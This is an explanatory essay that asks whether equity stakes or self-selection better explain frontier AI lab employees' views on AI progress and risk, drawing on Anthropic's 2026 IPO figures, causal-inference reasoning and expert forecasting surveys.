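# Do Equity Stakes or Self-Selection Explain What AI Lab Employees Believe About AI Risk?

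## What lab employees own and which of their beliefs are in question

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. They pay their staff partly in equity, an ownership stake in the company, and some of those stakes have become very valuable in the past few years. Outsiders often describe lab staff as more confident than other experts that AI will advance quickly and that the advance will go well.

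There are two competing explanations of that reputation. One is an incentive effect, in which somebody with a few million dollars of stock in an AI company has a reason to want AI to be both lucrative and safe, and gradually comes to believe that it is. The other is a selection effect, in which people who already thought AI would be powerful and manageable applied for the jobs, got them and stayed, while the doubtful and the frightened went elsewhere. In that case, employees held their beliefs before they received any stock. Both effects could operate at once, alongside other influences, since lab staff also see unreleased models and spend their days among colleagues who think as they do.

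The claim that lab employees are optimistic about AI needs testing. It combines several claims, because a person can be hopeful about one part of AI's future and pessimistic about another.

### How labs pay in equity

Start-ups usually give employees equity as stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, usually the share's estimated value on the day of the grant. If the fixed price is $3 and the share is now worth $83, the option is worth $80. If the share drops below $3, the holder leaves the option unused. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share once they have met certain conditions, mainly staying for a set time. The employee pays nothing for it, so it keeps some value as long as the share does.

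Equity grants vest, meaning the employee comes to own them in instalments, commonly over about four years at American technology companies. Anyone who resigns forfeits whatever has not vested. An employee halfway through a grant therefore has a stake in keeping the job as well as in the share price.

Vested stock in a private company is still hard to sell because there is no public market for it, and the best guide to its price is what investors paid in the last funding round. Staff who want to sell generally wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which the company lets them sell some of their shares. A stock market listing, or initial public offering (IPO), gives the shares a daily price and many potential buyers, but insiders usually may not sell for some months afterwards, a period called a lock-up.

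These rules may affect employees' beliefs as well as their wealth. An outside investor who loses faith in an AI company can sell the same day, but an employee with unvested or locked-up stock has to keep it. That is one reason to suspect, though not yet evidence, that the employee will look for grounds to feel good about holding it.

Employees' pay depends more on AI at some labs than at others. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI is still private and plans to list in 2027. In *AI people are very, very, very, very rich*, the economics writer Smith (2026) puts OpenAI's target valuation at $1.25 trillion. Google DeepMind staff receive stock in the parent company, Alphabet, whose value also depends on search advertising and many other businesses.

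### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic is the clearest case because its shares now have a public price and its prospectus discloses what staff hold. It began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised roughly $81 billion, which Stan describes as the largest IPO on record. In late May, private investors had valued the company at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

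Press figures for Anthropic's value in November differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, almost entirely because reporters counted the shares differently. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the prospectus puts the shares outstanding after the offering at about 13.4 billion, which makes the company worth $1.1 trillion at $83 a share. Most headlines gave $1.5 trillion, which Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) specifies is a "fully diluted" valuation. That figure implies about 18.1 billion shares, because it includes those that would be created if holders used their options and other rights.

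Reported valuations at the first day's close, $97.17 a share, differ in the same way. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives $1.27 trillion, and *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a rounded $1.3 trillion. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) gives about $1.76 trillion, which fits the diluted share count.

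| Date in 2026 | Share price | 13.4bn shares outstanding | About 18.1bn shares, fully diluted | Employee options and awards (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November (offer) | $83.00 | $1.11tn | $1.50tn | $235bn |
| 19 November (close) | $97.17 | $1.30tn | $1.76tn | $277bn |
| 20 November (close) | $88.30 | $1.18tn | $1.60tn | $251bn |
| 24 November (close) | $81.91 | $1.10tn | $1.48tn | $232bn |
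| 4 December (close) | $91.88 | $1.23tn | $1.66tn | $261bn |

Mixing the two counts makes the later fall look worse than it was. Smith's valuation drops from $1.5 trillion at the offer to $1.175 trillion a day after the debut, although the share price that day was still above the offer price. Anyone who bought at the opening trade of $111.50 did face a large loss. Faridi (2026) reported in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* that the stock touched $75.61 on 24 November before closing at $81.91, about 16% below its first close. It had recovered to $91.88 by the close on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026).

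According to the filing figures that Cameron cites, employees held around 1.8 billion options to buy shares at a fixed price averaging $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other awards. At the offer price, each option was worth about $80 on average, and the options and other awards together were worth roughly $235 billion. This is close to the $232 billion, or $44 million per employee, that Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. Andrew Benson, whom Smith quotes, gives a larger estimate of $331 billion, or $62 million per employee, but he assumes a valuation of $2 trillion, which the company passed only briefly on the first day. The share would have to lose more than 96% of its offer value before the average option became worthless, so in practice these options rise and fall in value like shares.

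The per-head figures use the filing's count of about 5,300 employees at the end of September. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 1 November) gives "more than 2,500", which is correct only as a minimum. Individual holdings vary widely around the average because early hires own far more than recent ones. *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (IANS, 2026) reports one set of model-based estimates, in which about 5,100 staff, or 96%, hold more than $1 million, nearly 2,800 hold more than $10 million and around 600 hold more than $100 million. Fore, citing CNBC, puts at least 400 in the top group. Nobody has published a list of individual holdings, and the difference between 400 and 600 is a fair measure of how rough these models are.

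Most of this wealth is still in unsold stock. According to Fore, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and another 35% becomes eligible after the company reports its 2026 earnings. That is looser than the usual lock-up, but it leaves staff heavily exposed to the share price. According to MarketWatch, non-founder directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees could have sold 315 million shares on the first day, but no outsider yet knows how many they sold. Further batches, which include investors' shares, become eligible for sale on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, and a much bigger one follows the full-year results.

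Anthropic also issues its employees a special Class E stock, but under the terms in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), those shares carry votes on a few matters and no economic rights, so they give nobody a financial reason to believe anything. The seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which Fore estimates could total over $100 billion. A pledge changes who benefits from a high share price, but a person who means to fund good causes with the stock still wants it to be worth a lot.

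### Four beliefs inside "optimism"

A person can expect both very fast progress and great danger, and this has been close to the company position at Anthropic. Several former employees told Nolan that its founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leadership was not taking safety seriously enough. The founders then began building frontier models themselves. Inquisitr reports that in the video for investors before the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei spoke of a possible "age of miracles" and of the need to manage the technology's risks carefully. A single scale from pessimist to optimist cannot describe this combination of beliefs. At least four beliefs need separating, and employees' financial stakes create different incentives for each.

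**How soon powerful AI arrives.** Owning the stock gives employees a reason to believe that powerful AI will arrive soon. A valuation above a trillion dollars makes sense only if revenue keeps growing very quickly, and one academic whom Cameron interviewed, Gerry Tsoukalas of Oxford, said that the price assumes Anthropic "wins at absolutely everything". The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones, and says Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals without it. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. An employee who came to think that powerful AI was thirty years off would have to conclude that the shares were badly overpriced. But the stock gives employees less reason to believe in extremely fast progress. Progress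 fast enough to let competitors catch up, or to prompt governments to intervene, could hurt any one company, and someone who expects AI to make money unimportant has less reason to care about the stock.

**How likely a catastrophe is.** Shareholders have some financial reason to think the risk is low, because talk of catastrophe invites regulation, unsettles customers and makes hiring harder. But the direct financial incentive is weaker than it looks. If AI kills everyone, the shares become worthless along with every other asset, so a purely financial investor has little reason to lean towards a high or low estimate of that risk. The pressure on employees is more likely to be psychological, because growing rich from work they think may end in disaster is uncomfortable, and a lower estimate of the danger relieves the discomfort.

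Employees may also have a financial reason to emphasize danger. Some critics argue that warnings about powerful AI double as advertising, since a product that might threaten humanity must be very capable. If they are right, a lab gains when its staff talk about danger, so employees who voice alarm in public are not necessarily acting against their financial interests. This argument can explain public statements, but it gives nobody a financial reason to believe privately that catastrophe is likely. It also predicts that a company selling shares would play the danger up. Anthropic's prospectus did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan notes, but companies have a legal motive to list every risk they can think of, and Mowshowitz found the treatment brief and the danger downplayed "quite a lot". That is one critic's reading of one document, but it suggests that when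 Anthropic most needed investors, it judged that sounding like a normal company would sell better. It is therefore unclear which way financial incentives push this second belief.

**Whether one's own company makes the outcome safer.** Here, equity favors one answer much more clearly. "Yes" helps the company recruit staff, reassure customers and keep the goodwill of regulators, and it lets an employee keep vesting with a clear conscience. Shareholders in Anthropic and OpenAI each gain from thinking well of their own company, so the profitable answer differs by employer. Anthropic told Nolan that it wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety and a careful lab can also succeed commercially. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knows regard Anthropic as the company most likely to bring about the catastrophe. No agreed measurement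 settles such a dispute, so a person's interests can easily influence their answer. But equity favors the belief that the company can make AI safer at little cost to its profits. An employee who thinks the company will make the world safer by giving up large profits holds a view that is bad for the share price.

**Whether development should slow.** Employees who own stock in a lab have a clear financial reason to oppose a slowdown by that lab alone. Anthropic has reportedly asked job applicants how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate, quoted by Fore, admitted that they would not be happy. It is harder to tell whether a slowdown that binds every lab would help or hurt shareholders. It would delay revenue and could leave labs with computing commitments they no longer need, but it might also preserve the leaders' positions,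 keep newcomers out and reduce what every lab spends on racing. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will pace its development only if the rest of the industry does too. A shareholder would want that position, but a sincere person would also hold it if they thought that stopping alone would hand the lead to someone less careful.

If equity influences what lab staff believe, the effect should be easiest to see in their views of their own employer and of whether it should stop alone, and hardest to interpret in their estimates of catastrophe. People who call lab staff optimistic usually mean those estimates, and they may be wrong. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and its staff have spoken openly about the risks. They could well be more pessimistic than the average computer scientist but more hopeful than the safety researchers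 who refused to join them, so whether they count as optimists depends on the comparison group.

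## Why a difference in views does not reveal its cause

Suppose researchers ask lab staff and a sensible comparison group the same question, and the lab staff answer differently. An incentive effect and a selection effect would look the same in that single round of answers.

### The missing comparison

Statisticians define the effect of a job on someone's beliefs by comparing what the same person would believe with and without the job. Let Y(1) be the probability of an AI catastrophe that an engineer would give if she worked at a frontier lab, and Y(0) the probability she would give at the same moment if she worked elsewhere. These are her potential outcomes, and Y(1) − Y(0) is the effect of the job on her. If she works at the lab, a survey can record Y(1) but not Y(0). *Causal Inference* (2025) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name that goes back to a 1986 paper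 by Holland, and treats it as a missing-data problem.

Researchers therefore work with averages. Write L₁ for the average answer of lab staff, L₀ for the average answer the same people would have given without their lab jobs, and O₀ for the average answer of outsiders. A survey measures L₁ and O₀. Subtracting L₀ and adding it back leaves the gap between them unchanged:

L₁ − O₀ = (L₁ − L₀) + (L₀ − O₀)

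The term L₁ − L₀ is the average effect of the job on the people who hold it. L₀ − O₀ is the gap that would have existed had they not taken it. This is the selection effect, which *Selection Problem*, a set of teaching notes, calls selection bias. The equation is arithmetic, so it holds whatever the truth about AI labs. Separating the two effects requires knowing L₀, which no survey of beliefs can measure directly.

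If lab staff put the risk at 20% on average, L₀, the average they would have given without the job, could in principle be anything from 0% to 100%. The job might therefore have lowered their estimate by as much as 80 points or raised it by as much as 20. Narrowing that range requires an assumption or some other kind of evidence. No lab hires by lottery, but a lottery would provide that evidence. L₀ would then differ from O₀, the average among outsiders, only by chance, and the rest of the gap between the two groups' views would be the effect of the job. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, describes this balancing of the two groups as the fundamental benefit of randomisation.

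Even an accurate figure for L₁ − L₀ would apply only to people who took the jobs. *Estimation of Causal Effects* points out that two groups can differ in how they respond to a treatment as well as in their starting points. Owning stock may easily sway somebody who already trusts the company, or it may have no effect because that person's views can't move any further. Either way, a government could not use the figure for staff to predict how its own AI adviser would react to owning the same shares.

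### Equity, information and colleagues

A lab job simultaneously brings equity, access to unreleased models and internal results (the inside information effect), and new colleagues with their own assumptions (socialisation), so L₁ − L₀ combines the effects of all three.

The numbers in this example are invented. Outsiders put the chance of a catastrophe at 15%. Staff at one lab would say 25% if they didn't work there, because the lab attracts people who worry about AI more than most. Owning equity lowers their estimate by 8 points, inside information raises it by 3, and colleagues have no effect, so staff say 20%. The surveyed gap of +5 points is the sum of a selection effect of +10 and a job effect of −5. A critic who says equity has made staff less worried and a defender who says the survey shows them more worried than outsiders would both be right.

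Very different histories can produce the same two survey answers:

| Invented case | Outsiders say | Staff would have said without the job | Equity | Inside information | Socialisation | Staff say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried recruits whom equity reassures | 15% | 25% | −8 | +3 | 0 | 20% |
| Selection alone | 15% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Typical recruits whom internal results alarm | 15% | 15% | 0 | +5 | 0 | 20% |
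| Calm recruits among worried colleagues | 15% | 12% | −2 | 0 | +10 | 20% |

Adding up the parts in this way assumes that they work independently, which may not be true. Suppose the internal results in the first case would have raised the estimate by 6 points among staff who owned no stock, but raise it by only 3 among shareholders, who find reasons to discount bad news. Counting equity first gives −8 for equity and +3 for information, while counting information first gives +6 for information and −11 for equity. The total is −5 either way, but the share attributed to equity depends on the order. For real employees, who have both the stock and the information, −11 is the more useful figure because it compares their estimate with what it would be if they had the same information but no stock.

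### Three stages of selection

The standard account of how a workforce comes to think alike is from Ben Schneider's address to fellow organisational psychologists, published in 1987. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, summarise it as a cycle in which organisations attract people who resemble their members (attraction), choose the similar ones from among the applicants (screening, which Schneider called "selection"), and lose the misfits (attrition).

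Attraction affects who applies, before the company has done anything. People who think advanced AI is many decades away have little reason to apply to a lab that expects it soon. Those who think building it will kill everyone have a strong reason not to apply, unless they also think they can reduce the danger from inside. Applicants should therefore tend to expect fast progress, but on average they could be either more or less worried about the danger than outsiders.

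The LessWrong post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* uses a simple model to illustrate screening. It supposes that a project has a 10% chance of destroying the world and that people's estimates of that chance vary at random. A company that hires only people whose estimates are low enough to make the project acceptable ends up with staff who sincerely but wrongly believe it is fine. This can happen without anyone changing their mind or owning shares. A discussion below the post adds that recruiters need not ask about risk, because a preference for "culture fit" could have the same effect without anyone noticing.

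Attrition is harder to handle, because it removes people whom the job has already affected. Suppose 100 recruits all arrive estimating the risk at 20%. Half of them are frightened by internal results, raise their estimates to 40% and resign. The remaining 50 still say 20%. A researcher who surveyed everyone on their first day and now surveys current staff would find no change, although the job doubled the estimates of half the intake. Counting the leavers as outsiders would also mislead, because their higher estimates would widen the gap between staff and everyone else. A study has to follow leavers as a separate group.

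It is uncertain how strongly this cycle works in ordinary companies. *ASA Theory* (Billsberry, 2004) reviews the research. The largest study, by Schneider and colleagues, covered 12,739 managers in 142 American organisations and found that managers' personalities differed from one organisation to the next. A study of 93 top management teams at American banks found that executives who differed more from the rest of their team were more likely to leave. However, research on 344 managers in four British organisations found evidence of attraction and screening but no sign of attrition.

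Billsberry then tested attraction directly. He compared the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with those of people looking for similar work elsewhere and of the companies' employees and senior managers. Applicants shared values with others in their line of work, but once he allowed for that, he found no link between their values and the particular company. If AI is similar, much of the sorting happened when people chose the field, and comparing lab staff with the general public would make it look like an effect of the labs. However, utilities do not recruit people by promising to transform civilisation, so his result may understate how much a lab's stated mission matters to applicants.

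Similarity within an organisation does not show that its members were alike when they joined. Billsberry's background material includes a 1961 study of a liberal American women's college, where many students from conservative homes adopted liberal attitudes to win their classmates' acceptance. A survey of the graduating class could not have distinguished this socialisation from selection.

Money can also drive selection. *Unconscious Economics*, another LessWrong post, argues that incentives motivate people consciously, reinforce habits they are not aware of, and determine who succeeds. If a video site pays per view, creators whose natural style is a little sensational gain audience and influence, even if no creator changes anything. At a lab, employees worried about AI risk who would otherwise resign might stay to avoid losing unvested stock, which would make the staff as a group more worried.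 Promotions might have the opposite effect by giving enthusiasts more say. Neither process is an incentive effect in the sense used here, because nobody's belief changes. So even if selection explained the whole gap, equity could still have helped to produce it.

### How money could change a belief

The incentive explanation rests on motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one has a reason to want. In *Mindful Economics*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2016) treat beliefs as something people value, much as they value goods, and trade off against accuracy. A belief can be comforting, or it can be useful because confidence helps people persevere and convince others. Believing that their lab is making the world safer could both comfort employees and help them recruit.

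Bénabou and Tirole describe three ways people deceive themselves. Strategic ignorance means avoiding sources that may contain bad news, as when an engineer never opens the safety team's report. Reality denial means finding grounds to discount the bad news, as when she reads the report but explains it away. Self-signalling means creating evidence through one's own actions, as when she spends an afternoon a week on safety work and then takes her own diligence as a sign that the company is careful. None of this requires conscious dishonesty, and intelligence does not reliably prevent it. In studies Bénabou and Tirole cite, people who scored highest on tests of reflective thinking were less prone to self-serving errors on neutral questions but more prone to them on politically charged ones.

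Their theory applies most directly to equity in its account of what they call stakes-dependent beliefs. The more people hold of an asset that they cannot easily sell and that would be worth less in the bad case, the stronger their incentive to explain away bad news. Unvested stock fits that description closely. Experiments in which researchers assigned stakes at random support the general mechanism, but they do not yet show how large the effect is at AI labs.

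They also argue that people's beliefs are most easily biased when their errors have little effect on them. An engineer's forecast of next year's revenue affects when she sells her shares, so an error costs her money. But her estimate of extinction risk has almost no effect on whether extinction happens. Equity could therefore distort her view of the danger without affecting her business judgement, even though the shares would be worthless after a catastrophe.

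In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) models how denial spreads through an organisation. Members work on a joint project, and each person's payoff depends partly on what the others do. Everyone receives the same news about the project's prospects, then decides whether to put in effort. If the news is bad, a member can accept it and make no effort, or suppress it and enjoy some hope at the risk of wasted effort. When colleagues' misplaced enthusiasm is harmless or helpful, the news is easier to bear and fewer people suppress it. When that enthusiasm makes a bad situation worse, accepting the truth means accepting a larger loss, so each person's denial gives the others a stronger motive to deny it too.

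As long as members care about hope to a moderate degree, the same group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial when

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

Here q is the probability of good news, θH is the value of effort if the project is sound, and θL is its value if the project is unsound, which is negative because effort then does harm. The share of each member's payoff that depends on colleagues is 1 − α. With invented values of q = 0.9, θH = 1 and θL = −2, the left side is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. If colleagues determine 80% of a member's payoff, the right side is 1.6 and both outcomes are possible. If they determine only 10%, the right side is 0.2 and only one outcome is possible.

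According to Bénabou, the groups most at risk work on new and complex technology with a large upside and a rare but disastrous downside, and their members have few ways out. A frontier lab whose staff hold stock they cannot sell is much like such a group. The fit is imperfect, because an AI catastrophe would also reach outsiders, who cannot escape it either and have the same wish not to think about it. Lab staff differ from outsiders in their share of the upside and their responsibility for the outcome. The evidence for the organisational model is also weaker than the evidence for the psychology behind it. Bénabou wrote that no formal study of motivated cognition in a whole firm yet existed, and he relied on investigations of failures such as Enron and the space shuttle accidents, written by people who already knew the outcome.

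Self-censorship also makes the cause of a difference in views harder to identify. Bénabou cites the psychologist Irving Janis's list of groupthink symptoms, which includes self-censorship and an illusion of unanimity. Suppose a doubter at a lab keeps quiet to protect her unvested stock. The money has changed her stated belief, meaning what she tells colleagues and surveyors, but not her held belief. Her colleagues, hearing no doubts, may assume she agrees and become more confident themselves. Equity would then have changed what they think without any of them reasoning about their own shares.

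### When belief determines the holding

A researcher could compare employees within one lab to see whether those with the most stock are the most optimistic. That comparison suffers from reverse causation, because employees partly choose how much stock they own. People who believe in a company will accept more of their pay in stock if they have the choice, and will sell less of it in a tender offer.

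Two engineers might receive identical stock grants worth $2 million. One expects the company to succeed and keeps all the stock, while the other has doubts and sells half. A survey a year later would find that the engineer with $2 million in stock is more confident than the one with $1 million. If thousands of staff acted this way, equity and optimism would be strongly correlated even though owning equity had not changed anyone's views.

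Enron shows how hard it is to identify the cause of employees' beliefs, even in hindsight. Bénabou reports that its employees' pension portfolios averaged 58% company stock, and that most never moved out of it although they could have at nearly any point. He offers this as an example of people ignoring danger because their fate was tied to the firm's. But employees who were confident for other reasons would also have kept their shares. Bénabou also acknowledges that a stake can follow from an earlier choice to join, in which case hopeful beliefs justify a decision already made. Beliefs and holdings could then reinforce each other for years.

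The problem affects some beliefs more than others. The writer Jasmine Sun has been interviewing frontier lab researchers off the record, and in his introduction to a podcast with her, Qureshi lists fear of a "permanent underclass" among the motives she found. Someone who expects AI to destroy the value of ordinary work has a good reason to own part of a company that builds it, so large holdings could correlate with short timelines even among people who dread the result. An employee who expects the world to end soon might instead sell their equity and spend the money, in which case large holdings would also correlate with low estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

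### Why controlling for rank or tenure can mislead

Researchers usually correct an unfair comparison by controlling for other differences, which means comparing only people who are alike in those respects. Senior and long-serving staff own more stock, which is a reason to control for seniority and tenure. But controlling for either can make the answer less accurate, because employees' beliefs help determine who is promoted and who stays.

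In a hypothetical company of 400 employees, half have large equity grants, awarded for technical skill, and half have small ones. Each half contains 100 people who believe in the company and 100 who doubt it, so equity and belief are unrelated. The company promotes everyone who has either the skill or the belief, which makes 300 senior staff. Of the 200 with large grants, half are believers. All 100 with small grants are believers, because they were promoted for their belief. A researcher who compared only senior staff would wrongly conclude that large grants make people doubt the company.

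At Anthropic, the earliest employees own the most equity, and most of them came from the AI safety community. A raw comparison might therefore show that employees with the most equity are the most worried simply because of who joined first. Comparing people who joined in the same year removes that problem but introduces two others. The comparison leaves out people who have left, and much of the remaining difference in holdings comes from who chose to sell. It is safer to control for characteristics that predate the equity, such as a person's training and the views they expressed before applying, and to use the size of the original grant instead of current holdings.

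### Who argues for which explanation

Few writers on AI labs claim that money explains everything. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* starts from a company's financial interests but focuses mainly on selection and organisation. For a firm that cares only about money, the post argues, bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad, so it would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world to avoid the certain loss of 20% of its market share. It could do this even if almost every employee objected, by hiring people with convenient beliefs, replacing dissenters or keeping teams from pooling what they know. The author presents these as possibilities and does not claim to know which matter most.

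An OpenAI employee who replied to the post guessed that selective hiring is "very real", since many people who worry about extinction refuse to join and those who care a lot often leave under stress. The employee doubted that the company hides much from its staff. They also thought that quite a few senior people no longer work for financial gain, because highly capable people who mainly want money leave after a few years. If that is right, the employees with the most stock may be the least influenced by it. These are one insider's impressions of one company.

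The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. Even so, its essay *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats money and status as part of the explanation but not the biggest part. It puts more weight on habituation to high risk. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei has calmly put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. The essay also suggests that many people who quote such figures may not feel them to be true. It describes selection among founders as well, saying that people who fully grasped the danger did not start AI companies, and that those who did start them had convinced themselves things would be fine.

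MIRI's writers say they know this because they spoke to many of the founders beforehand. Systematic records of such conversations would be valuable, but the essay gives none, and it is mainly about leaders rather than ordinary staff. The phrase "convince themselves" also makes the explanations harder to separate. A person who expects to own a large part of a company has a reason to think well of it before owning anything, and a candidate with a job offer has the same reason on a smaller scale. The incentive may therefore have already influenced people's views when they are surveyed just before joining.

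*Researchers United*, a Brookings piece by a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, argues that technical staff are a better safeguard than their bosses because they hear more criticism, have less ego at stake in changing their minds and have less incentive to maximise the value of company stock at all costs. The comparison is plausible, but staff can still have a strong financial incentive, since a stake that is modest beside a founder's can be nearly everything an engineer owns. The piece appeared in early 2025, well before Anthropic's listing put average employee equity in the tens of millions of dollars. It also warns that some labs are tempted to hire only "true believers", and that new hires may be more enamoured of their employer than established colleagues are. If so, enthusiasm is highest before much equity has vested, which selection explains more easily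 than an incentive that grows with the holding.

### Where the explanations make different predictions

Each of these explanations could produce the same survey gap, but they predict different results when a person's circumstances change, or when people have only the stock or only the information. Each cell below shows the expected result if its explanation were the only one at work. Real data would reflect the effects of several explanations at once.

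| Finding to look for | Incentive effect | Selection effect | Inside information effect | Socialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants' views before any offer | Like those of similar non-applicants, unless they already count on the equity | Already different | Like those of similar non-applicants | Like those of similar non-applicants |
| One person's views after joining | Move towards what favours the share price, further with a larger grant | Do not move | Move with internal results, in either direction | Move towards the team's view, whatever the grant |
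| Share price jumps for reasons unrelated to AI | Views move | No change | No change | No change |
| A rule forces an employee to sell most of the stock | Views drift back | No change | No change | No change |
| People with inside access but no equity | Think like outsiders | Depends on who chose them and how | Think like staff | Think like staff if they work closely with them |
| People who leave but keep their shares | Keep the favourable views | Differed from stayers before they left | Keep what they learned until the public catches up | Drift towards their new colleagues |
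| Staff of rival labs compare their employers' safety | Each side favours its own | Each side favours its own | No general tendency to favour one's own | Each side favours its own |
| A lab publishes what only its staff knew | Gap with outsiders remains | Gap remains | Gap shrinks | Gap remains |

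## Surveys that compare AI company staff with other experts

A few researchers have asked lab staff and other experts the same questions, which is the most direct way to find out whether lab staff think differently. The groups differed little in how fast they expect AI to advance, but more in what they think rapid progress would do to the economy. The results provide very little evidence about how dangerous lab staff think AI is.

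### What company staff expect by 2030

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI company staff as a separate group, alongside economists, AI policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days. Participants estimated how likely a panel of experts would be to judge each scenario the best match for reality.

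The final sample included 27 AI company staff. For most results, including these, Karger and colleagues group them with 25 policy researchers as "AI experts". On average, the AI experts gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.1%, the moderate one 45.9% and the rapid one 16.1%. Economists gave 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. The public gave the rapid scenario the highest probability, 18.1%, and superforecasters gave it the lowest, 12.6%.

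The combined figure still limits how unusual the company staff's answers can be. If the policy researchers gave rapid progress the same 14% as the economists, the company staff averaged about 18%. If the policy researchers averaged 10%, the company staff averaged about 22%, and if they averaged 20%, the figure for company staff falls to about 12%. The company staff may therefore have thought rapid progress somewhat more likely than the economists did, or slightly less likely.

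Forecasts varied much more within each group than between the groups. The middle half of the AI experts gave the slow scenario probabilities from 16.5% to 60%, while the averages for AI experts and economists differed by half a percentage point. Group membership is therefore a poor predictor of a person's forecast.

Karger and colleagues sent about 2,200 invitations, including some duplicates, to staff at the organisations with the largest or best-performing models and at the best-funded private AI companies. Thirty people completed the survey, a response rate of about 1.4%, compared with about 4.5% for policy researchers. The survey took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour, which is little incentive for someone with millions of dollars in stock. People who build tools on top of other companies' models were also eligible, so some respondents may not work at a frontier lab. The researchers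 adjusted the economists' results to account for who had replied, but did not adjust the smaller groups' results, which they warn describe only the people who took part.

### A panel with few lab employees

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that collects new forecasts from the same people roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, with answers from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy experts.

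The researchers compared every pair of groups on 68 forecasts about AI's progress and use, for a total of 408 comparisons. Only 32 of these (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. They concluded that the groups largely expect similar futures, and that this casts doubt on the popular idea that AI company employees are more optimistic about fast gains.

At the 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 20 significant results in 408 comparisons, so 32 is somewhat more than expected. But the 68 forecasts came from only 14 questions, each asked for several dates or levels of confidence, so one chance difference could easily show up several times. Half of the comparisons did not involve industry staff.

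A bigger problem is that only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. Some of the other 56 worked for smaller model developers or well-funded AI companies, but many of the 56 may have had no stake in any of the best-known frontier labs.

Lab staff were also less likely to take part. Of the 1,640 industry people on the researchers' lists, 57 took part, or 3.5%, compared with 8% to 11% for the other groups. Staff of the ten developers with the most computationally demanding models made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues roughly doubled the weight of these respondents in the overall averages, raising their share to 16%, but the views of their colleagues who declined remain unknown. The tests comparing the groups used unweighted answers.

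The panel includes so few lab staff that it could miss a sizeable difference between their views and those of other experts. By a rough calculation, a comparison of the 20 employees of the five leading companies with the 263 experts outside industry would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.65 standard deviations, which is about 10 percentage points for the probability of rapid progress. If outsiders averaged 23% and lab staff 30%, the comparison would probably not detect the difference.

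The wording of one question may also have hidden differences between the groups. To forecast the speed of AI progress, panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute first reported their answers as the chance of each scenario. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 20% of the panel to call it rapid. Because economists and industry staff were predicting the same vote, their answers could be similar even if their own views differed. Critics raised the error in a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised its report. The wording cannot explain why the groups also agreed on questions with a measurable outcome, such as AI's future scores on a mathematics test.

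In February 2026 the panel answered a shortened version of Karger and colleagues' survey. The table shows the median answers to both versions. Medians need not add up to 100%.

| Survey and group | People | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Middle half of answers for rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Karger and colleagues, October 2025 to February 2026** | | | | | |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 52 | 30% | 50% | 15% | 5–20% |
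| Economists | 69 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 7–20% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 41% | 46% | 10% | 5–15% |
| Public | 401 | 30% | 45% | 19% | 5–25% |
| **LEAP, February to March 2026** | | | | | |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 126 | 20% | 55% | 23% | 12–30% |
| Computer scientists | 51 | 25% | 51% | 15% | 10–25% |
| Economists | 54 | 25% | 50% | 20% | 10–30% |
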